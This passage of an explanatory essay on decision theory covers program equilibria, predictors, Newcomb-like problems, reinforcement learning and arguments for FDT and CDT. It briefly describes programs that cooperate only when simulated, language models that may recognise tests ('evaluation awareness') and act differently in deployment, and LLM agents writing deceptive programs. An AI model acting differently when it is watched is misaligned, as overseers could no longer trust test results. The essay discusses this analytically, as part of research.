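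CupodBot reverses the rule and cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large enough, because Löb's theorem now leads to a proof of defection, even though the rule sounds more generous. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Neither program refers to payoffs, so swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each into the other, and they must therefore take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

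Limiting the length of proofs can also make the outcome depend on how a program is written. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against every program except CupodBot, it acts like an unconditional cooperator. DupocBot cooperates with an unconditional cooperator because the proof it needs is short. To cooperate with the searching program, DupocBot would have to prove within k symbols that a search through proofs of up to k symbols will fail. That proof may need more than k symbols, and whether it does depends on an unsolved problem in logic. If it does, DupocBot cannot predict that the program will cooperate, even though the program is certain to do so, as in Agent Simulates Predictor.

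### Running the opponent

Running a program avoids the search for proofs, but two programs that begin by running each other will never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) builds on a remedy that Oesterheld proposed in 2019. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running its opponent. Otherwise it runs its opponent and copies its action. When two copies of the program meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually ends with a copy that cooperates without starting a new one. If ε is 5%, the average chain has 19 simulations.

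An opponent that always defects gets $3 in the 5% of cases where Oesterheld's program cooperates without checking, and $1 in the rest, for an average of $1.10. An opponent that always cooperates gets $2. Cooperating is the better choice as long as the program cooperates without checking less than half the time. The program isn't strictly unexploitable, but it is simple to write and treats opponents the same way if they act the same way. It also works on large neural networks, even though it may be impossible to prove anything useful about them.

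| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |
| Oesterheld's program | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates with probability ε |

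With three players, each simulation has to start two more. If ε is 5%, the process has only about a 5% chance of ever finishing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines the number of layers of simulation in advance. The programs also have to store and reuse results, because otherwise the expected running time can still be infinite.

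### What a single run misses

If a program makes random choices, one run shows one choice but not its probability. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which an investor has $3 and can either keep it or send it to a trustee. Money she sends doubles to $6, and the trustee can keep all of it or return $4. Suppose the investor's program runs the trustee's program once and sends the money only if that run returns the $4. If the trustee's program keeps everything with probability q, choosing afresh each time it runs, the trustee's expected payoff is

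(1 − q) × (2 + 4q)

An honest trustee, with a q of 0, gets $2. One who cheats a quarter of the time averages $2.25, because the simulated choice may be honest when the real one isn't. The investor averages only $3 against this trustee, the same as if she had kept her money. If she runs the program twice and requires an honest result both times, the trustee's expected payoff becomes (1 − q)² × (2 + 4q), which is highest when the trustee never cheats.

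Extra runs are harder to arrange when the other program also runs simulations, because each run may start several more. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without a shared source of random numbers, programs that only run each other can't sustain every outcome that programs that compare each other's text can.

Even with shared random numbers, Cooper and colleagues' solution doesn't respond to behaviour alone. A program may also have private random numbers, and the others need to guard against one that uses them to cheat unpredictably. Ideally, they would check whether its output depends on those numbers, but by Rice's theorem, no method can do this for every program. Cooper and colleagues therefore check whether the program reads the private numbers at all. A program that reads one and ignores it is treated like a program that uses it, which may include punishment, while a program with the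 same policy that never reads the number is not. A program's text can always be checked for a certain line, so there will often be a practical reason to go by the text even when behaviour is what matters.

Running a program also reveals more than its output. One program might return an answer in a millisecond, while another needs an hour and a lot of memory to reach the same answer. Anyone who runs both can tell them apart, and a predictor who allows each program only a second has to guess the slower one's output. Security engineers call such leaks side channels. A predictor could remove this one by recording only the output and making every run last as long as the slowest, but that would take extra work and time.

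The predictor also needs to know what input the program will receive. Suppose the only input is a 64-bit number, the usual size in a modern computer. It has about 18 billion billion possible values, and testing a million of them every second would take more than 580,000 years. Reading the program can make this much easier. If the program only checks whether the number is even, two tests are enough. A good predictor will often have to read a program first to learn which inputs are worth testing.

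### Language models as readers

Language models can now predict what some programs will do by reading their text. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave several models the text of 239 programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was correct about 88% of the time. The models were less accurate about programs that use randomness.

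The researchers also replaced all the names in the programs with meaningless strings. This doesn't affect what a program does, so a predictor that responded only to behaviour would give the same answers. The best model's accuracy fell slightly, from 87.6% to 84.2%. A weaker model that answered without step-by-step reasoning fell from 68.5% to 49.8%, so it must have relied heavily on names. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

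The test covers only a small part of each program's policy, so it can't distinguish Tit for Tat, which copies its opponent's previous move, from a program that always cooperates.

In another experiment, agents based on a language model wrote a new program in each of ten rounds, after seeing the opponent's program from the previous round. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and later relied more on the record of play, as people do. Agents instructed to use deception sometimes wrote programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent, although this did not earn them much more than their opponents. Reading such a program shows at most what it will do in the current round. The language model that wrote it is a much larger program and may submit a different one in the next round.

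*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code, a practical alternative to formal proof. These interpreters can be wrong, so it matters how much programs must know about each other to cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues tested eight programs that received only partial information about their opponents. In some trials, the information reflected how similarly two programs behaved, and in others how similar their texts were. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 50%, full cooperation became an equilibrium once information about behaviour removed 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. With information about texts, 7% was enough. When programs required certainty, either kind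 of information had to identify the opponent completely.

Texts worked as well as behaviour because the players could choose only from the eight programs, so nobody could rewrite a defector to look like a cooperator. The texts worked rather like nationality in the passport officer's version of Newcomb's problem. If players could write their own programs, similarity of text would probably be a much less reliable guide.

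### Telling a simulation from the real thing

A program that makes no random choices always gives the same output for the same input, so it can act differently in a simulation only if something about the input is different. For example, the clock might show an impossible date, or a message might look like a test. Against Oesterheld's program, a program that cooperated in simulations and defected in the real game would get $3 every time, compared with $2 if it always cooperated.

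Cooper and colleagues prevent this by making simulated and real inputs look alike. Their programs drop the first few random numbers from the shared sequence before passing it to a simulated program. The rest looks like any other random sequence, so the simulated program can't detect the simulation. A CDT agent facing a predictor that simulates her in Newcomb's problem may also be unsure whether she is in the simulation, which is why she may take one box.

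A program that behaves well only in simulations can't deceive a predictor who knows its whole policy, because the policy includes what it does on the real input. A proof about that input would reveal the defection without running the program. The program can still deceive a predictor who sees only its responses to tests. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, and neither player randomises over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore defect.

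The same difficulty arises with language models. Developers rely on tests to judge how a model will behave, but models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that does so may still behave the same way elsewhere, but if it didn't, good test results wouldn't reveal it, because they show only what the model does in situations that look like tests. To learn its policy in ordinary use, developers would need tests that the model can't distinguish from real tasks, or a way to predict its behaviour from its internal workings.

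## Learning and planning with limited computing power

Developers test a language model to learn its policy. An agent facing a predictor has the reverse problem of finding out which parts of its own policy others are responding to. Thought experiments skip this step by telling the agent the predictor's rule. Otherwise the agent would have to learn the rule from experience and then work out the best policy against it, and both tasks can be enormous even in a small world.

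### Counting policies

Suppose an agent acts ten times, with two possible actions each time, and makes one of two observations after each action. It may have to act after any string of zero to nine observations, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 decision points. A policy without randomness picks one of two actions at each point, so there are 2^1023 such policies, or about 9 × 10^307, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

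UDT, taken literally, compares all of these policies. If the environment responds only to actions, a planner can do much less work by starting at the last step, finding the best action for every possible past, and working backwards. Even if we count pasts that differ only in the agent's actions as separate cases, there are only 349,525. This method works because what the agent would do in other situations doesn't affect what happens in this one. That is no longer true once a predictor responds to the whole policy.

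The agent also can't safely choose the best action in each situation while treating its other choices as fixed. Suppose a predictor pays $10 if the agent would go left in both of two situations, $5 if it would go right in both, and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects to go right in one situation does best by going right in the other, so it may never get the $10. Dai's original version of UDT, which chose one output at a time, could settle on the $5 in this way. The later version avoids this by choosing all the outputs together.

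Describing the environment is just as hard. The function from policies and histories to observations needs a probability for each history under each policy, which is 1,023 × 2^1023 numbers. In a thought experiment, the agent can learn from one sentence, "Omega pays people who would pay on tails", that almost nothing else about its policy matters. An agent learning from experience would have to discover this for itself.

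### An environment that nobody can learn

Some environments give a good outcome to agents with one exact policy and a terrible outcome to all others. There is one such environment for each of the 2^1023 policies, and an agent that doesn't know which one it is in can only guess. Even if it could start again after each failure, each attempt would rule out only one policy. An agent that is right at 1,022 of the 1,023 points gets the same terrible outcome as one that is right at none, so a failure doesn't show where the mistake was. No learner can do well across this whole family of environments, whereas each of the evil problems described earlier defeats only one theory.

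Ordinary environments can also be impossible to learn if they contain traps, which are mistakes the agent can't undo. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) considers environments in which the best value is still achievable after any finite sequence of actions. For any countable class of these, a single policy achieves the best possible value in every one. An environment that requires one exact policy is a worse trap than most, because it can penalize the agent for what it would do at a point it never reaches, so the agent can't even experiment safely.

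Such an environment can also harm an agent that isn't in it. Suppose a UDT agent starts with a 1% probability that somebody will pay $1,000,000 to any agent that would go left at all 1,023 points. It then makes observations that rule this out, and finds that going right would earn it $100. UDT doesn't revise its initial probabilities, so the agent still counts going right as an expected loss of $10,000 (1% of $1,000,000), and goes left. It will go left at every point, whatever it observes, unless it expects to gain more than $10,000 in total by going right.

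### Letting each choice count separately

One way to make the problem manageable is to assume that a change in what the agent would do at one point always has the same effect, whatever the rest of its policy is. Environments with this property are "locally affine" (an affine function is a linear function plus a constant). Let π(k) be the probability that the agent takes the first of its two actions at decision point k. After any given history, the chance of the first of the two observations is then

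c + m(1) × π(1) + m(2) × π(2) + … + m(1,023) × π(1,023)

The constant c and the weights m can differ between histories. That makes 1,024 numbers for each of 1,023 histories, or 1,047,552 in all. A computer can easily store that many, but each extra step multiplies the total by about four.

The absolute values of the weights form an "influence measure". A weight of 0.03 means that switching actions at that point changes the chance of the observation by three percentage points. With glass boxes and a 99% accurate predictor, the chance of seeing box B full is 0.01 + 0.98 × π(full), where π(full) is the probability of taking only box B on seeing it full. The part of the policy that covers seeing box B full therefore has an influence of 0.98, and the other parts have none.

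For any one observation, the influences can't add up to more than 1. Compare a policy that takes the first action wherever the weight is positive with one that takes it wherever the weight is negative. The probability of the observation differs between them by the sum of the influences, and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. This rules out the environment that requires one exact policy, because every choice there would have to have a large influence.

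The same limit makes it less likely that a UDT agent will be stuck with a bad plan for ever. If similar amounts are at stake, the effect of a choice on the first observation outweighs its ordinary consequences only where its influence exceeds the agent's chance of reaching that point. Since the influences add up to at most 1, the chances of reaching all such points add up to less than 1, so on average the agent reaches fewer than one of them. (Later observations have influences of their own, which complicates the calculation.)

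Whether an environment is locally affine depends on how its predictors work. It is if the predictor simulates the agent once, in one situation, possibly chosen at random, and acts on the result. It isn't if an investor demands two honest runs from a trustee's program. She sends the money with probability (1 − q)², where q is the program's chance of cheating, so the effect of a little more honesty depends on how honest the program already is. Environments with PrudentBot are also excluded, because it checks two clauses of its opponent's policy and cooperates only if both are satisfactory. So are some environments without predictors, such as a combination lock that gives no feedback until the last digit.

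An agent can still use an affine approximation of other environments, much as a straight line approximates a short stretch of a curve. The approximation is good for small changes to the agent's current policy. For large changes, it can give probabilities below 0 or above 1, in which case the limit on total influence no longer holds.

### The Surprise Game

Even in a locally affine environment, an agent can't always choose its actions one at a time. In the Surprise Game, it can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if the monster is ready. The monster is ready with probability p, which is also the probability that the agent chooses to fight. The expected utility is

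(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

This is highest when p is 1/4, where it equals 9/16. Each observation's probability changes in proportion to p, but the agent's utility depends on the product of two of these probabilities. If the agent fights 10% of the time, fighting slightly more often raises its utility, but if it fights 40% of the time, fighting slightly more often lowers it. The agent therefore needs to know roughly how often it will fight before it can work out what to do.

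An agent with limited computing power can start from an estimate of its own policy and improve it gradually. For each decision point, it needs to know only how a small change in its action there would affect total expected utility. That is 1,023 numbers instead of a million, although they change as the policy changes. In the Surprise Game, a cruder rule also works. The agent fights whenever it estimates its probability of fighting at less than 1/4, and otherwise takes the safe reward. If its estimates are good, they stay near 1/4, and it fights about a quarter of the time without tossing a coin. The rule fails against a monster that can work out the estimates, because the monster would be ready every time.

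Gradual improvement can also stop too early. An agent that goes right in both situations gets $5. It would lose money by going left slightly more often in either one, so it never reaches the $10.

### What reinforcement learners settle on

So far the agent has had a correct description of its environment. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead. A value-based learner, which is a common type, estimates the average reward for each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries others. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such learners do when rewards also depend on their policy.

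The opening example is a trial in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know that day's style, so they treat the car the same either way, and the results favour careful driving. But if manufacturers then sell cars that are always careful, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of these cars. Journeys take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but not the effect of being known to drive carefully.

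In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the closed box with probability p, the agent's probability of one-boxing. The closed box is worth 10 when full, and the other box is worth 5. One-boxing therefore earns 10p on average, and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. A learner that tries both while p stays about the same finds that two-boxing earns 5 more. It then two-boxes more often, which lowers p, and it ends up earning 5 a round when always one-boxing would have earned 10.

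A policy is "ratifiable" if every action it might take is at least as good as any alternative, given that the agent is following that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing only the actions it rates highest, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. On any other policy, it would eventually rate a different action higher and change its policy. They also prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment is continuous, meaning that small changes in policy have only small effects.

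The table applies this definition to four problems. In the third, the agent earns 10 for avoiding Death, 5 for meeting him in Aleppo and 0 for meeting him in Damascus. Death chooses between the cities with the same probabilities as the agent. In the fourth, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who also uses the agent's probabilities. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10.

| Problem | Best policy | Average reward | Ratifiable policy | Average reward |
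|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | always one-box | 10 | always two-box | 5 |
| Surprise Game | fight 1/4 of the time | 0.5625 | fight half the time | 0.5 |
| Death in two cities | Aleppo 2/3 of the time | 6.67 | the same | 6.67 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | always the same move | 0 | each move 1/3 of the time | −3 |

A learner may never settle on a policy. In simulations of the third problem, learners that reduced their randomness slowly enough reliably found the best mixture, but in rock-paper-scissors they kept changing. An agent that always plays rock draws every round, but paper then looks like a certain win, and once the agent plays paper, scissors looks better. Bell and colleagues suspect that these learners never settle, but have proved this only for a different three-action problem, in which learning pushes the agent away from the only ratifiable policy.

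A learner can also keep one-boxing by luck. If it stops experimenting early enough, it never finds out that two-boxing would pay 5 more.

These results depend on what the predictor forecasts. If she forecasts each actual choice, including those the learner makes only as experiments, one-boxing usually coincides with a full box and the learner soon prefers it. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary learning problem. In the experiments in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), standard learners facing Newcomb's problem learned the action with the highest expected utility. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, because a predictor with the source code may know a program's probabilities without knowing which action it will pick.

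The obvious remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. A manufacturer could sell careful cars in one city and aggressive cars in another, wait for local drivers to get used to them, and then compare the results. An agent that faced glass boxes repeatedly could follow each of the four policies for 100 rounds and count how often box B was full. This is practical when there are only a few policies and the predictor detects changes in policy. It doesn't help an agent that faces the problem only once, such as a hitchhiker who will need only one lift.

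Some predictors respond to what the agent would do in so many situations that the agent also has to understand its own behaviour. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, built test problems in which the environment contains a copy of the agent's program. The environment can create any number of clones of the agent, give them any history, and base the agent's reward on what they do. In Bell and colleagues' model, by contrast, the imagined situations can differ from the real one only in the latest observation. Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent has to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such problems, so its average score measures how well it can reflect on itself.

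### Planning for the worst case

An agent that can't assign sensible probabilities to its possible environments can instead choose the policy with the best worst case. Infra-Bayesianism builds on this idea. Unusually, when an observation rules out part of a problem, an infra-Bayesian agent still counts what its policy would have earned there. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees tails gives the present situation a weight of one half and adds half of what its policy would have earned on heads, so paying is still worth $45, as it was before the toss.

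In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first working agent of this kind. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box contains $1 and the closed box contains $10 or nothing. The agent compares policies that one-box with different probabilities. It one-boxes when the predictor's accuracy is above 55% and two-boxes below that, which is the best policy in each case.

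However, the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that it has nothing to learn. It also has no uncertainty to guard against. It succeeds because it evaluates policies instead of actions, and any agent that calculated the expected value of each policy would succeed too.

The agent's caution matters in their other tasks, where rewards depend only on actions. In one, it chooses between two levers that pay 1 or nothing. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change every round, perhaps chosen by an adversary. The agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Some Bayesian agents did worse in the worst case, but Aryal and colleagues had given them extreme initial beliefs and note that a uniform prior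 would also have led them to choose the second lever.

The agent does learn in the last task. One lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to find out which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The table shows the median regret, which is how much less the agent earned than it could have with full knowledge.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian agent's initial estimate | Bayesian agent's regret | Infra-Bayesian agent's regret |
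|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than the Bayesian agent when the Bayesian agent's beliefs were badly wrong, but its caution hurt its performance in safe worlds. None of the tasks required an agent to discover that its environment was responding to its policy. All were single-step problems with few possible outcomes, so the number of policies was never an obstacle.

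### Not knowing one's own policy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent's own policy as something the agent has to learn. The agent assigns probabilities to "universes", each of which includes an environment and the agent's policy, and revises them after each action and observation. When it considers an action, it gives less weight to universes in which it would be unlikely to take that action, so it chooses as if its action determined which universe it lived in.

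This gives it a reason to cooperate with agents like itself. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and suppose that, whichever action it considers, the agent gives probability w to universes in which the other player does the same as it does. In the rest, the other player cooperates half the time regardless. The expected payoffs are

- cooperating: 2w + (1 − w) × 1 = 1 + w
- defecting: w + (1 − w) × 2 = 2 − w

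Cooperation is better when w is above one half. The agent can learn w by seeing how other players' actions match its own, without reading anyone's source code.

This is a form of EDT, so an agent that faces the glass boxes only once will still take both when it sees that they are full. Meulemans and colleagues also measure how much an agent's policy reveals about its environment, which they call "functional similarity". They admit that this measure could reflect some other connection between the policy and the environment, so it doesn't distinguish a predictor who models the agent from one who relies on a trait that correlates with the agent's choices.

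The agent's predictions become accurate if it gives the true universe some probability from the start, a condition called a "grain of truth". This is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains the agent itself. Adding the agent to its own list of possibilities may change how it reasons, and then the list describes the wrong agent. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with an idealised predictor that can make forecasts about programs that consult it. They prove that such a predictor exists mathematically, but the proof doesn't show that it is practical to run.

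They also prove that limited planning can cause failure even when the condition holds. For any fixed number of steps an agent looks ahead, there is an environment and a choice of initial probabilities under which the agent never learns to respond in the best way to its own beliefs.

### Predictors have limits too

The general model allows an environment to respond differently to every one of 2^1023 policies. No agent could learn all these responses, and no actual predictor could come close to distinguishing all the policies. To know a policy completely, a predictor would have to find out what the agent would do at all 1,023 decision points, and most real problems have many more than ten steps. An employer who imagines an applicant alone with the till considers only one or two situations, so her response can't depend on the rest of the applicant's policy.

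The restricted models are therefore more realistic than the general one, but they describe different predictors. Local affineness suits a predictor that makes a single check, but not one that requires an applicant to pass several. Bell and colleagues defend their assumption of continuity by arguing that a predictor can rarely extract exact probabilities from source code and will have to estimate them by sampling. But a bank that refuses a loan when a credit score falls one point below its limit responds abruptly to a small change, even if random errors in the score would smooth this out on average. An agent that has learned to deal with one kind of predictor may therefore do badly against another, and it needs some experience of how a predictor responds to tell which kind it is facing.

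## How much such predictors should count when theories are compared

A theory's results also depend on which predictors its followers meet. Yet the most familiar argument for one-boxing is based on results. Philosophers know it by the question one-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

### The argument from results

Set out in full on behalf of FDT, the argument has four premises:

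1. A decision theory should help an agent get what she values, so a theory is better if its followers can expect to get more.
2. Anybody can invent a problem that rewards the followers of one theory. The comparison should therefore cover only problems in which results depend on what an agent would do, which means extensional problems or some smaller class of them.
3. Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker belong to that class.
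4. Across the class, followers of FDT do at least as well as followers of CDT and EDT, and sometimes better.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold something close to this, though they are careful about the last premise. They claim that a general-purpose theory may match or beat its rivals in all fair problems, if somebody can define fairness properly, and that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses. The last premise is false for extensional problems as a whole, because every theory has an evil problem in which some rival does better. A defender can fall back on the claim that followers of FDT do better on average across the most common or most important problems, but the argument then needs a weight for each problem.

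Yudkowsky and Soares report that Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and David Lewis, rejected the argument because they thought problems like Newcomb's unfairly punish rational behaviour. On this view, one-boxers are rich because the predictor pays people to be irrational. Causal decision theorists support the charge of unfairness by comparing one-boxing with giving up smoking in the lesion problem. Leaving one box behind can't fill the other, just as not smoking can't remove a lesion.

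Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "this problem rewards irrationality" explains a theory's success only if we already know that the theory is bad. We know that choosing alphabetically is bad because it fails almost everywhere. Saying the same of FDT without pointing to such failures assumes what is in dispute. Critics think they can point to failures, such as burning to death in Bomb, but then their case rests on the judgment that FDT chooses wrongly in those problems.

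Yudkowsky and Soares also insist that the predictor punishes two-boxers, not rational agents. The swap test reveals a difference between the two, though a causal decision theorist will see little, since she thinks that rational agents are two-boxers. The predictor would also leave box B empty for somebody who took both boxes out of confusion, so the predictor isn't punishing rational thinking, though she may still be punishing a rational act.

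### Fairness in causal terms

A causal decision theorist can also define fairness in causal terms. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that Newcomb's problem is clearly unfair, because the predictor punishes people who pick the most useful option, and usefulness is a causal notion. The commenter considers the Prisoner's Dilemma fair.

But the predictor's rule doesn't depend on usefulness. Suppose box A contains a bill for $1,000 instead of a prize, and the predictor still fills box B for anyone who will leave box A behind. Followers of CDT now leave box A and collect the million. Whether they do well under the same rule therefore depends on what is in box A.

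Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published much of his report, raises a more serious difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks what it means for an outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour. If evidential dependence is enough, EDT will often do better than FDT. If the dependence has to run through what would happen if she acted differently, causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the closed box, which she can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which followers of FDT do better in many fair problems, but he considers it tailored to FDT.

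The swap test avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't rely on any of these kinds of dependence, and people on all sides can apply it in the same way. Newcomb's problem passes the test. However, the test only selects the problems used to compare theories, and people still have to decide how to score agents on them. Ranking agents by the average result of their policies favours theories that choose policies. A causal decision theorist can agree that Newcomb's problem is extensional and still object that the agent is choosing an act rather than a policy, after the contents of the box are settled.

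### Two ways of keeping score

With glass boxes and a predictor who is 99% accurate, agents who would take only box B on seeing it full (one-boxers) are much richer on average than agents who would take both (two-boxers), because one-boxers see a full box 99% of the time, compared with 1% for two-boxers. But two-boxers do at least as well in the same situation. When box B is full, a two-boxer gets $1,001,000 and a one-boxer gets $1,000,000. When it is empty, each takes the $1,000. If an experimenter instead filled half of the boxes at random, two-boxers would average $501,000 and one-boxers $500,500.

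Schwarz prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about", and thinks that selfish followers of CDT generally do better by that test. He accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, and admits that he can't prove his test is better.

Schwarz's main example resembles the ransomware story. A blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay threatens to reveal a ruinous secret unless you give her $1, and you know you will never be in a similar situation again. According to FDT, you should refuse. Schwarz finds this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. But he grants that an engineer designing an agent to have a good life overall would consider which problems it would face.

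The engineer could also get good results through what agents care about, since this may help them do well among predictors without any change in their decision theory. A blackmailer will leave alone a CDT agent who is plainly too proud to pay, just as Frank's thief leaves the angry man's briefcase alone. Schwarz applies the same idea to twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and her twin serves ten. Suppose each twin minds the other's sentence as much as her own, so that she wants to minimize their combined sentence. If the other confesses, that total is ten years whatever she does. If the other stays silent, it is two years if she is silent too and ten if she confesses. CDT can therefore recommend silence. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that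 such problems practically never arise in a world like ours.

Schwarz also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he values even a miserable existence. FDT therefore tells him to have children. A follower of CDT with the same father has no children and is happier. The follower of CDT benefits because another person followed a different theory, as in the problem where a predictor simulates a TDT agent and then offers the boxes to somebody else.

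### Beneficial dispositions and rational acts

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) denies in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that faring well is the test of rationality. He first disputes that followers of FDT fare best. He says that academic philosophers will think them silly, that a government could torture everyone who believed the theory, and that somebody could give a million dollars to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. He thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, because it also ties money to a judgement about a decision problem.

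The swap test distinguishes between these examples, as it did between the two mind readers. His comparison works for the prize, which depends on policy, but not for the torture, which is a punishment for a belief.

He also claims that followers of EDT do best in the smoking lesion problem, because they are less likely to smoke and non-smokers are healthier on average. This doesn't follow. If the lesion doesn't influence which theory people adopt, followers of EDT have it as often as anyone else. They give up smoking because of their theory, are no healthier for it, and lose a pleasure worth $1,000. They would be healthier only if people with the lesion were less likely to adopt EDT, but then the groups would differ in more than their theories.

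A defender of FDT could count only the utility that comes from the output of an agent's decision procedure. But a causal decision theorist could count only the utility that acts cause, and an evidential decision theorist only the utility that acts indicate. Each theory would score best by its own standard, so Bentham's Bulldog concludes that no theory's score is an argument against the others.

His central objection is that a disposition can be worth having even if acting on it would be irrational. Suppose everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor will wake you only if she forecasts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. She is 99.9% accurate, and waking is very good for you. People disposed to cut off their leg are much more likely to wake. But after thirty years you are already awake, and he thinks it would be crazy to cut off your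 leg then.

This case has the structure of Parfit's hitchhiker, because you are rescued first and give something up afterwards. But losing a leg is worse than paying the driver, and you have promised the predictor nothing. Someone who would pay the driver but keep the leg may therefore be paying because they promised to, not because the driver predicted it.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that something like FDT might describe the dispositions one would want to have, but he denies that it describes rational choice. He takes decision theory to be about rational choice, not about how one should program an AI. This distinction protects CDT from the objection that one-boxers end up richer. It also makes it harder for him to appeal to results, as he does when he says that followers of CDT and EDT get more utility in Bomb. They get more only if we score each situation separately, a method one-boxers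 reject.

### Theories as treatments

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) argues that results should be the main evidence in decision theory. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist, who tests whether a drug works before asking why. In his view, decision theorists should likewise work out who does well in thought experiments before looking for general principles.

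He takes the idea partly from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails and told them they would win a prize if a partner in another room said the same. A large majority say heads, so they win much more than half the time. On the usual game-theoretic analysis they should pick at random, which would win only half the time. Schelling concluded that the best rule people can find for such a game is a rational rule, however they justify it.

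An experiment measures the effect of changing one thing while controlling for others. Greene argues that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem are imagining different experiments.

| What the experimenter changes | Best choice with closed boxes | Best choice with glass boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The act, while the contents of box B stay the same | both boxes | both boxes |
| The act, while the prediction varies with it | one box | both boxes |
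| The agent's decision theory | one box | one box |

In the last experiment, an agent's decision theory influences the forecast, so the experiment is about causes. Greene infers that someone can favour one-boxing and still care only about causal effects. He rejects EDT as a success-first theory because it does not remain successful when the boxes are transparent.

Many philosophers object that rational choice depends on what an agent believes, while success depends on what the world is like, so a careful person with false beliefs may do worse than a careless person who gets lucky. Greene answers by describing the agent's beliefs in full, imagining a situation in which they are accurate, and comparing average results there.

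A further difficulty is that Greene's result requires people to have their decision theory before the forecast is made. Greene uses a version of Newcomb's problem from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a psychologist forecasts on Friday whether you will refuse $1,000 on Monday, and deposits $1,000,000 in your bank account if he expects you to refuse. Suppose an experimenter could give people a decision theory. If she gave them a one-boxing theory on Thursday, they would usually find a million in the bank. If she waited until Sunday, after the deposits, the same theory would leave them $1,000 poorer than a two-boxing theory would. The earlier date is the right one for someone who wants to know which theory to adopt for life or teach her children, but on Monday she can't choose which theory she had on Friday.

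### Do prizes for theories cancel out?

Anyone who relies on results has to deal with prizes for particular theories. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, which replies to Bentham's Bulldog, argues that these prizes cancel out because each has a mirror image. It gives names to one such pair:

- In Newcomb's Revenge, the agent may take or leave $1,000. A predictor also gives her $1,000,000 if she would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.
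- In Newcomb's Apology, the agent has the same choice, but the predictor gives her the $1,000,000 if she would take only one box in Newcomb's problem.

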